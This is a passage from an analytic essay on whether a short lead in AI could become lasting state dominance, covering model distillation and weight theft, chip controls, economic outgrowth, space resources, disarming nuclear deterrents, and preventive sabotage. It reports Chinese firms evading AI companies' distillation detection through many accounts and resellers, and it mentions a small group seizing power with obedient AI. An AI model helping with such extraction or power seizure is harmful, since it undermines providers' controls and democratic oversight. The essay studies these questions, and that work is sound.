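Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become much harder to imitate. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work together comes from the experience of large teams and cannot be fully written down. Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships before the First World War, whereas China struggled to match the American F-22 a century later, despite far better opportunities for espionage. China has since built its own stealth fighter in large numbers, so the argument explains a long delay better than it predicts permanent failure.

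Someone who steals the plans for an aircraft still needs a factory and thousands of experienced people to build it. A similar obstacle makes chips hard to copy, but it does little to protect AI models. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the finished product, so a thief with enough suitable chips could have the model running almost at once.

### The nuclear club

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The effort to prevent their spread helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries much smaller than the number able to build the weapons, but it did not preserve anyone's monopoly.

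*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) argues that keeping other states from getting the bomb was a central aim of American strategy, comparable to containing the Soviet Union. The United States used treaties, sanctions, promises of protection and arms sales, and sometimes considered force. It applied these to friends as well as enemies. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for defence, to abandon their nuclear programmes.

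The United States also worked with its main enemy, the Soviet Union, to keep other states from getting the bomb. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, model this as collusion, like two companies agreeing to keep others out of a market. Each superpower had some reason to let its own allies have the bomb, but stood to lose if the other's allies got it too. So each restrained its own side, and together they made it more attractive for other states to go without the bomb. The United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, including West Germany. The plan had been an obstacle to agreeing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with Moscow.

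This failed when one of the states had a higher priority. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it kept sending aid while Pakistan worked on a nuclear bomb.

Restricting supply was part of the effort to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would not sell. Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while the few successful later ones took about 17. But he attributed much of the slowdown to rulers who interfered with their own scientists, so supply restrictions can't explain all of it.

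A state with a monopoly would find this hard to repeat. Each superpower could police its own allies and gained from the other's restraint. A single holder would have to do all the policing, and its strongest rival would be one of the countries it was trying to stop from getting the technology.

### How quickly AI models leak

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost gone. That assessment covers 2025, and the report also warned that benchmarks were becoming less reliable. The later estimates of six to nine months are a better guide to the end of 2026.

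Chinese AI companies would be further behind if they couldn't draw on American work. ChinaTalk describes an estimate of the effect by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit is larger, because Chinese companies can also wait for expensive training data to get cheaper and use research ideas that Americans have already tested. All these figures are rough, since there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

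Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation means prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another. It saves a great deal of computing. American companies now use more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. A competitor can train on the resulting answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives an example from within one company. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

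Chinese companies have copied capabilities from American models on a very large scale. Anthropic first reported that three of them had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. In September it put the total at over 180 million messages, collected by five companies in five months. That month, American security agencies named six companies and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The companies hid where their requests came from by using resellers known as "transfer stations".

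Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning and try to detect the accounts involved. Anthropic believes its measures have reduced the data collected by 90–99%, but they may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, and it expects people to find ways round them. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect programming skills, because a customer who pays for model-written software has to receive the code. ChinaTalk points out that a rival can train on that code and check it by running tests.

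Distillation is unlikely to put anyone in the lead. Epoch AI guesses that it makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and notes that a company still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself. Chan also credits Chinese researchers with real innovations, especially in getting more out of limited hardware.

Stealing a model's weights would be quicker, and the leading companies probably could not stop a determined government from doing it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), summarising a Financial Times story, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level should withstand ordinary cyberattacks but not the most capable state espionage. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, another account of the story, adds that there is no evidence so far that Chinese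 hackers have stolen either company's models. Tighter security can also reduce a company's lead by slowing its research, as Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

Emigration has spread less knowledge than Slater's example might suggest. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. But China needs returning experts less than it once did. Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

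### Chips have been easier to withhold

The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and blocked the sale of EUV machines to China. In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of more of the tools for making them.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even this output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch expects the stockpile of such parts to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips need, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects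 Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, uses satellite images to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch's finding that this is only 7% of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, and that China is short of chips, not electricity.

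China's total computing power is harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two different methods, but describes the figure as unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten. The Russian site ServerNews reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that the Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million now and 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the 2027 total. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. The United States recently tightened its rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Zhipu has allegedly postponed some of its models as a result.

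The controls have also encouraged the Chinese chip industry, which they were meant to hold back. Chan thinks they slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term, because they persuaded the government to make self-sufficiency a priority. Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. This is compatible with Epoch's figures, since Huawei can take a large share of a market where Nvidia's sales are restricted and still make very few chips by world standards.

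American exporters still want to sell to China, just as British machine makers wanted to sell abroad. Since January 2026 the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell China the H200, a more capable chip than the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China also has bargaining power, because Nvidia relies on minerals whose supply China dominates.

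Even a huge advantage in chips gives a fairly short lead in models. Each improvement in a model takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of only about 13 months. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from less Chinese competition, argues that stricter export controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is much shorter than the atomic monopoly, although a year could matter far more if AI were improving very quickly.

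### Would leaks slow once AI did the research?

Nearly all the cases above involve human researchers, and some people who study AI expect monopolies to last longer once AI systems do the research. Far fewer people would then know the important secrets. A foreign government could not recruit a spy among the researchers or offer one of them a better job, and the leading state's AI would probably be good at defending that state's computers. The state could also keep its best models to itself, so that nobody else could train a model on their outputs.

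Fast research might protect a state's lead even more than secrecy does. Suppose a rival's engineers need a year to learn to make a product by taking it apart. If AI has made research a hundred times faster in the leading country, the product will be long out of date by the time they finish.

That conclusion assumes the rival still relies on human engineers. A rival with somewhat weaker AI could use it for copying, which is usually easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. Much then depends on whether a six-month lead would keep widening, as adherents of the dominance doctrine expect. Epoch AI thinks the gap could start to widen within a few years, even if the leaders' advantage in computing power stayed the same. In economists' models, whether such a lead would grow without limit depends partly on how fast technology spreads.

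The argument is strongest for research ideas, because thousands of people would no longer know them. It is much weaker for the weights, because if an AI system can do the work of a whole laboratory, someone who steals its weights gets its ability to do research as well as its results, and can run as many copies as their chips allow. The leader would also still depend for some time on chip and machine makers in other countries, whose employees can be bribed or hired away.

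## Could a temporary lead in AI become permanent dominance?

A lead of a few months in AI would still matter decades later only if the leader used it to gain an advantage that rivals could not undo once they caught up. That might be an economy larger than all others combined, the resources of the solar system, or the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them. The economic route could work in theory, but the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading, which few states have managed for long. It seems unlikely that the leader could disarm a large nuclear power that was only months behind, though less so if AI progress became extremely fast.

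### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy was negligible beside its own. Davidson calls the piece speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Ordinary growth does not allow a temporary lead to become permanent dominance. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If one economy produces 30 units and another 20, and both double, they reach 60 and 40. The larger economy is still one and a half times the size of the smaller, and that ratio holds as long as both grow at the same rate.

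Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can't easily turn extra output into extra workers today. It could turn extra output into more chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with a formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

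Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is the number of years that have passed, and k determines how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size of the economy. If k is 0.001, an economy of 30 units starts out growing at 3% a year and one of 20 units at 2%. They then develop like this:

| Years passed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
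|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | About 3,000 | About 59 | 98% |

Four months later, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible. The formula only illustrates accelerating growth, and it becomes unrealistic near that point. Real growth would slow when energy, raw materials or new ideas ran short.

The smaller economy in this example is always 16 years and eight months behind the larger one, although the leader adds more and more output during that delay. The smaller economy reaches 30 units after 16 years and eight months, and 300 units after 46 years and eight months. If the leader stopped growing at some physical limit, the follower would reach the same level less than 17 years later. So even a country that had outgrown the world would eventually lose its dominance, unless it acted in the meantime to preserve it.

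Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. For one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output, output would have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks it could plausibly double in a matter of weeks at the limits of technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

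*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by White House economists, asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It treats the answer as uncertain and focuses on what economists can already measure, such as investment and adoption.

The Industrial Revolution opened a large and lasting gap between countries. In 1800, output per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high. But several countries industrialised, and none of them got far ahead of all the others. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a better precedent for a lasting gap between a group of rich countries and everyone else than for the dominance of one state.

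### Trade, suppliers and copying

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone, but countries trade, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while other countries traded with one another, and everyone had the same AI, the others would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

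Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share can't rise eightfold from its present 25%, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from one-third of it to eight-thirds, the share would be 73%. The comparison is generous, since Britain started from a small share and never came close to half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc would have an easier time than a single country.

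Another reason to keep trading is that no country makes everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. If the United States had produced more than half of the world's output before the break, it would still do so afterwards, and it would soon recover if output were doubling every year or even every week. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead. This argument assumes that countries would lose about the same share of their output, but a country that lacked one essential machine might lose far more than a rival that had it.

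Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing, partly because the leader's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI would give the United States plenty of cheap mental work, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are elsewhere, and American companies would earn more by selling AI services abroad. For example, an American AI system might show German workers how to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

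The American government could forbid such sales. That would make the country poorer at first in return for a larger share of world output later, and some of the customers might go to Chinese companies. Davidson doubts that Americans would want to exclude other democracies for this purpose. He thinks a ban could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading.

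A short lead also leaves little time to build up physical capital. Davidson considers an AI company with $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, and nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that, soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might by then have improved well beyond AGI.

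A country would start with much more capital. If it had a quarter of the world's capital and everyone else's stayed the same, it would need to triple its own to match the rest of the world combined. At one doubling a year, that would take about 19 months. Chinese models are currently six to nine months behind American ones, so the lead would probably run out before then unless it widened or construction became much faster.

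Members of a bloc might also worry that they would be left behind next. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might choose not to join the 51. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. The second reply is more convincing, but it applies to a country with more than half of world output, and at present only a bloc has that much.

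### Claiming resources in space

A country might use a temporary lead in AI to claim the resources of the whole solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect much of the rest would have far more energy than any economy on the planet. Rivals could later copy its technology, but very little would be left for them to claim.

Davidson thinks a temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Suppose fast growth gave one country 90% of world output. When it reached the limits of technology, the others would catch up, just as the smaller economy in the example eventually would. But if the country had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have that share after its rivals had equally good technology.

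It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, since other countries would want them too, especially if they feared being dominated by the winner. To get a much larger share, it would need a large advantage from arriving first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it might not restrain a state that no one else could stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on a legal framework for property claims in space to begin before an intelligence explosion, when there would be more time to think.

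Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his argument. That is a large omission, because collecting energy across the solar system would take a lot of visible construction, and other countries could attack the launch sites on Earth.

### Why wealth might not be enough

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a country with 99% of world output would not necessarily be able to tell a nuclear-armed state what to do. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to save it from a determined great power. Today its own nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

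Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer and former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reached a similar conclusion in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in coercing it.

Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poor country can win if it cares more about the outcome, and it usually will when another country is trying to dominate it, because its own survival is at stake.

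A country can make such bids only while it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence could provide a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to threaten retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects superintelligence to undermine that ability. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and that the leader could destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties.

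### What disarming a nuclear power would take

An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the other country's nuclear weapons at once, keep its leaders from ordering the launch of the rest, and shoot down any that were launched anyway.

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, seawater blocks radar, and they make so little noise that they have sometimes collided with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could be disastrous.

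Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a country with a large AI lead could overcome these difficulties. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and certain lasers could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. Three months earlier, Winter-Levy had discussed similar ideas and thought they would require an enormous number of drones and sensors, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

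The Cold War provides some support for both of them. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. So submarines can become vulnerable for years. But even then the United States could not have destroyed every Soviet submarine together with the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

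Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI could be more useful for finding these, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software that narrowed down the trucks' possible locations would shrink the area an attacker had to cover with nuclear warheads. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and dummy trucks, and Winter-Levy adds that the real trucks could drive faster.

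An attacker knows where missile silos are but has to hit them before the missiles launch. A government may "launch on warning", firing its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed. Pimpale suggests that submarine-launched missiles on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would shorten the warning time.

An attacker might gain more time by disabling the other side's command system. The American one is made up of more than 150 separate systems. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy finds cyberattacks the hardest threat to assess, because weaknesses almost certainly exist but defenders will also use AI to look for them. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. Each British nuclear submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may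 instruct the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

Missile defences would have less than 30 minutes to stop the surviving missiles, which would fly at 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that are often cheaper than interceptors. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The United States couldn't know where the launch would come from, so it would have to spread the interceptors around the whole planet.

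A perfect missile shield would still not be enough, because there are other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia, for example, is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory in advance, perhaps along the routes used to smuggle drugs.

Fearon's strongest argument is that nobody could be confident beforehand that such an attack would work. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could not rehearse it against the real target. As a rough illustration, a plan with 1,000 independent steps that each work 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of every step working. A well-designed plan would have backups for many steps, but the attacker would also have to estimate how reliable the backups were. The military researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining so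 much information from different sensors may be beyond any computer.

That makes an attack very risky, but a leader might still try one. Many academics think partial success would be almost worthless, because even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI could destroy 295 of an enemy's 300 missiles, some leaders in a desperate crisis might accept the risk from the other five.

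Fearon also objects that people can always imagine an AI with whatever ability their scenario requires. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of another country's weapons, but he doubts nuclear war would even be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

### Could AI make it affordable?

Pimpale agrees that a disarming attack has been nearly impossible so far, but thinks the main obstacle has been its cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The side with the missiles can always afford to build more than the other side can stop. If AI did most of the design, paperwork and engineering, the leading country's costs would fall and its rival's would not. In Pimpale's example, the interceptor would then cost $100,000, giving the defence the advantage. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten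 times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

The numbers are not quite consistent. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Getting to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction.

Even a tenfold reduction in the cost of rockets would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much they spend on work that AI might do. Research and development accounts for 28–48% of their costs and administration for another 21–22%. If both became free, the companies would still have 31–51% of their costs, so rockets would be two to three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production.

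AI could make satellites and interceptors a good deal cheaper without any progress in robotics, because many of their components are expensive mainly due to design and testing. Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But these savings alone probably wouldn't be enough to overcome a defender who can add decoys for very little.

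### A rival a few months behind

Many descriptions of a decisive advantage compare future AI with today's nuclear forces. The comparison makes the leader look stronger than it would be, because a rival also developing AI would improve its forces too. This is partly why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have doubts about racing.

According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military strength faster than its rival can adapt. If it does, the rival's weapons may be vulnerable for a time. The leader could outpace its rival because AI is improving very fast or because the rival's government is slow to respond.

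Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that the top AI companies are within a few months of one another, but that this would be a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly accelerated AI research. A rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at today's speed if research went ten times as fast, and 50 years if it went a hundred times as fast. Since the Cold War, five years of ordinary progress has not been enough for any large nuclear power to disarm another, but it's much harder to be confident that 50 years wouldn't be enough.

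In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what this could mean for submarines. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes underwater sensing advance ten times as fast. When the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensors would already be 50 years ahead of what had been expected for the end of its service. They offer this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, but it shows why a weapon meant to last for decades might be particularly vulnerable.

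The leader's ability to win would depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. No single level of capability would suddenly make it able to win. The leader could widen the gap by interfering with its rivals' AI projects and building up its own industry, so a decisive advantage might develop gradually.

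Building things would slow the leader down, even if AI designed them very quickly. The Trump administration estimates that its proposed Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A rival six months behind in AI would probably have comparable designs long before the shield was finished. It would also see the satellites and interceptors going up, and could build more missiles or hide them better.

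Other states would have much less warning of better software. Winter-Levy notes that if AI suddenly became able to find submarines or launchers in data a government had already collected, other states might not know. This seems the most plausible way for a short lead to make a disarming attack possible, though the attacker would still need enough weapons in place to destroy everything it had found.

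A lot also depends on which country the leader faces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers whether the United States could overcome China's nuclear deterrent and concludes "Probably not". China has only about 600 warheads, but its own AI industry could help it protect them, resist AI-driven persuasion and develop new weapons. As long as the United States was unsure of success, China would have time to make its forces harder to destroy.

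Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay suggests that the United States might not need to attack it, because Russia could become economically irrelevant and then collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, and the United States has limited influence over it even with an economy about 15 times as large.

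The smaller nuclear powers would be in a worse position, because they have fewer weapons and most of them depend more on other countries. North Korea, for instance, relies on China for food and oil. According to the essay, nuclear weapons would probably serve mainly to give a country more time, which helps only if it can use that time to develop AI or get it from someone else.

The leader could also demand a series of concessions, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. But nobody can know in advance which demand would provoke one, and sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record of changing nuclear-armed states' behaviour on issues they care about.

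A government that leads in AI might not know how large its lead is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and could fully test it only by launching an attack.

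## Would rival states accept a monopoly or fight it?

A state that expected to end up at a rival's mercy would have a reason to attack before that happened, even if both would be better off with a settlement. The chance of such an attack over AI looks fairly low at present, because governments doubt that a monopoly is coming and could not count on stopping one by force. The chance would rise if they came to believe a monopoly was coming. The leading state could try to reassure its rivals, but it would find it hard to make a believable promise about how it would use power it does not yet have.

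### Why a settlement can fail

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end would both do better to divide what they dispute the same way without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments still fight. One of his answers is that they disagree about how the war would end, since each knows things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to not exploiting its strength later. A rival that expects a worse peace later may then start a preventive war, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

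Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that a shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war. The rising state can offset a slow shift by conceding a little more each year, but when the shift is fast, everything it could concede today may be worth less than what the declining state is about to lose.

In an invented example, two states share an output of 1 a year. Each values any year's output at 0.9 times the previous year's, so all output from this year on is worth 10 today. One state expects its rival to gain a monopoly next year. If it goes to war now, it wins half of that total, worth 5, at a cost of 2, so war is worth 3. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole output of 1 this year. After that, the rival will have no reason to leave it more than 0.05 a year, which is worth 0.45 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.45, so the state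 fights.

Both states could do better with a deal than with a war. If the rival handed over 0.4 a year forever, the declining state would have 4 instead of 3. The rival would keep 6, compared with 3 from a war that cost it 2, so it would be willing to promise the 0.4 today. But the declining state knows that the rival could cut the payments to 0.05 once it had the monopoly.

Small changes to the numbers reverse the decision:

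| Situation | Value of war | Most that peace can offer | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly certain, war costs 2 | 3 | 1.45 | Fights |
| Monopoly certain, war costs 4 | 1 | 1.45 | Waits |
| Even chance of a monopoly, war costs 2 | 3 | About 3.5 | Waits |

In the last row, the state keeps getting half of the output if the monopoly never arrives. It would fight only if it thought a monopoly was more than about 62% likely.

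The example also assumes that a war settles the matter for good. An attack that involved a loss of 2 and only delayed the monopoly until the fourth year would be worth about −0.3, much worse than waiting. But sabotage that achieved the same delay with a loss of 0.2 would be worth 1.52, slightly more than peace. A state that would never start a war over a monopoly might still try to delay it through sabotage if it could do so while losing little.

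### Why AI might create the problem

In the late 1940s the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and expected to lose it, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. With AI, the main worry is that a state that has fallen behind will attack before the leader can pull away. To have a motive, that state would only need to believe that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, even though this remains doubtful.

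An intelligence explosion would be the kind of large, fast shift Powell had in mind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that such a shift weakens the usual reasons for expecting peace. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction, holding military talks and agreeing on confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months, and a government that thought it was about to pass a point of no return might attack on incomplete information.

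AI also makes Fearon's other cause of war, private information, more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman quote him in *The Manhattan Trap* and observe that China and Russia have clear reason to worry about such plans.

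### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states can prevent a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals first spy on the project and then covertly interfere with it, for example by degrading its training runs. If that fails, they attack its data centres or power supply, first with cyberweapons and finally with missiles. In their view, no state tries to get far ahead because each knows that the others can do this.

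"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the AI powers are already in roughly this position. It recommends that governments make the situation safer by stating how they would respond to particular actions, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals inspect some of their work.

A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project would have to act before the superintelligence existed, so it would have to rely on an estimate of the rival's progress. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in this respect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate and can wait until it has been attacked.

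Michael Mazarr of RAND considers this a serious weakness. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work instead. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

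These objections apply most strongly to missile strikes. Covert sabotage is cheaper and easier to deny, so a state might use it without being sure that its rival was close. Sabotage would delay the rival, as in the example above, but the rival would then disperse its computers, hide its best work and perhaps retaliate in kind. MAIM therefore seems more likely to slow a monopoly down than to prevent one, and repeated sabotage between nuclear powers clearly risks escalation.

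Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a less violent version in *Part III* of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant processor that checked for a valid operating licence, and each group of states could withhold the licences for much of the others' computing power. This veto would let countries that were behind demand that the leader slow down or share its technology, though Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it regularly. But the leader would first have to agree to the chips, which would mean giving up much of what it hoped to gain from leading.

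### How likely is a preventive attack?

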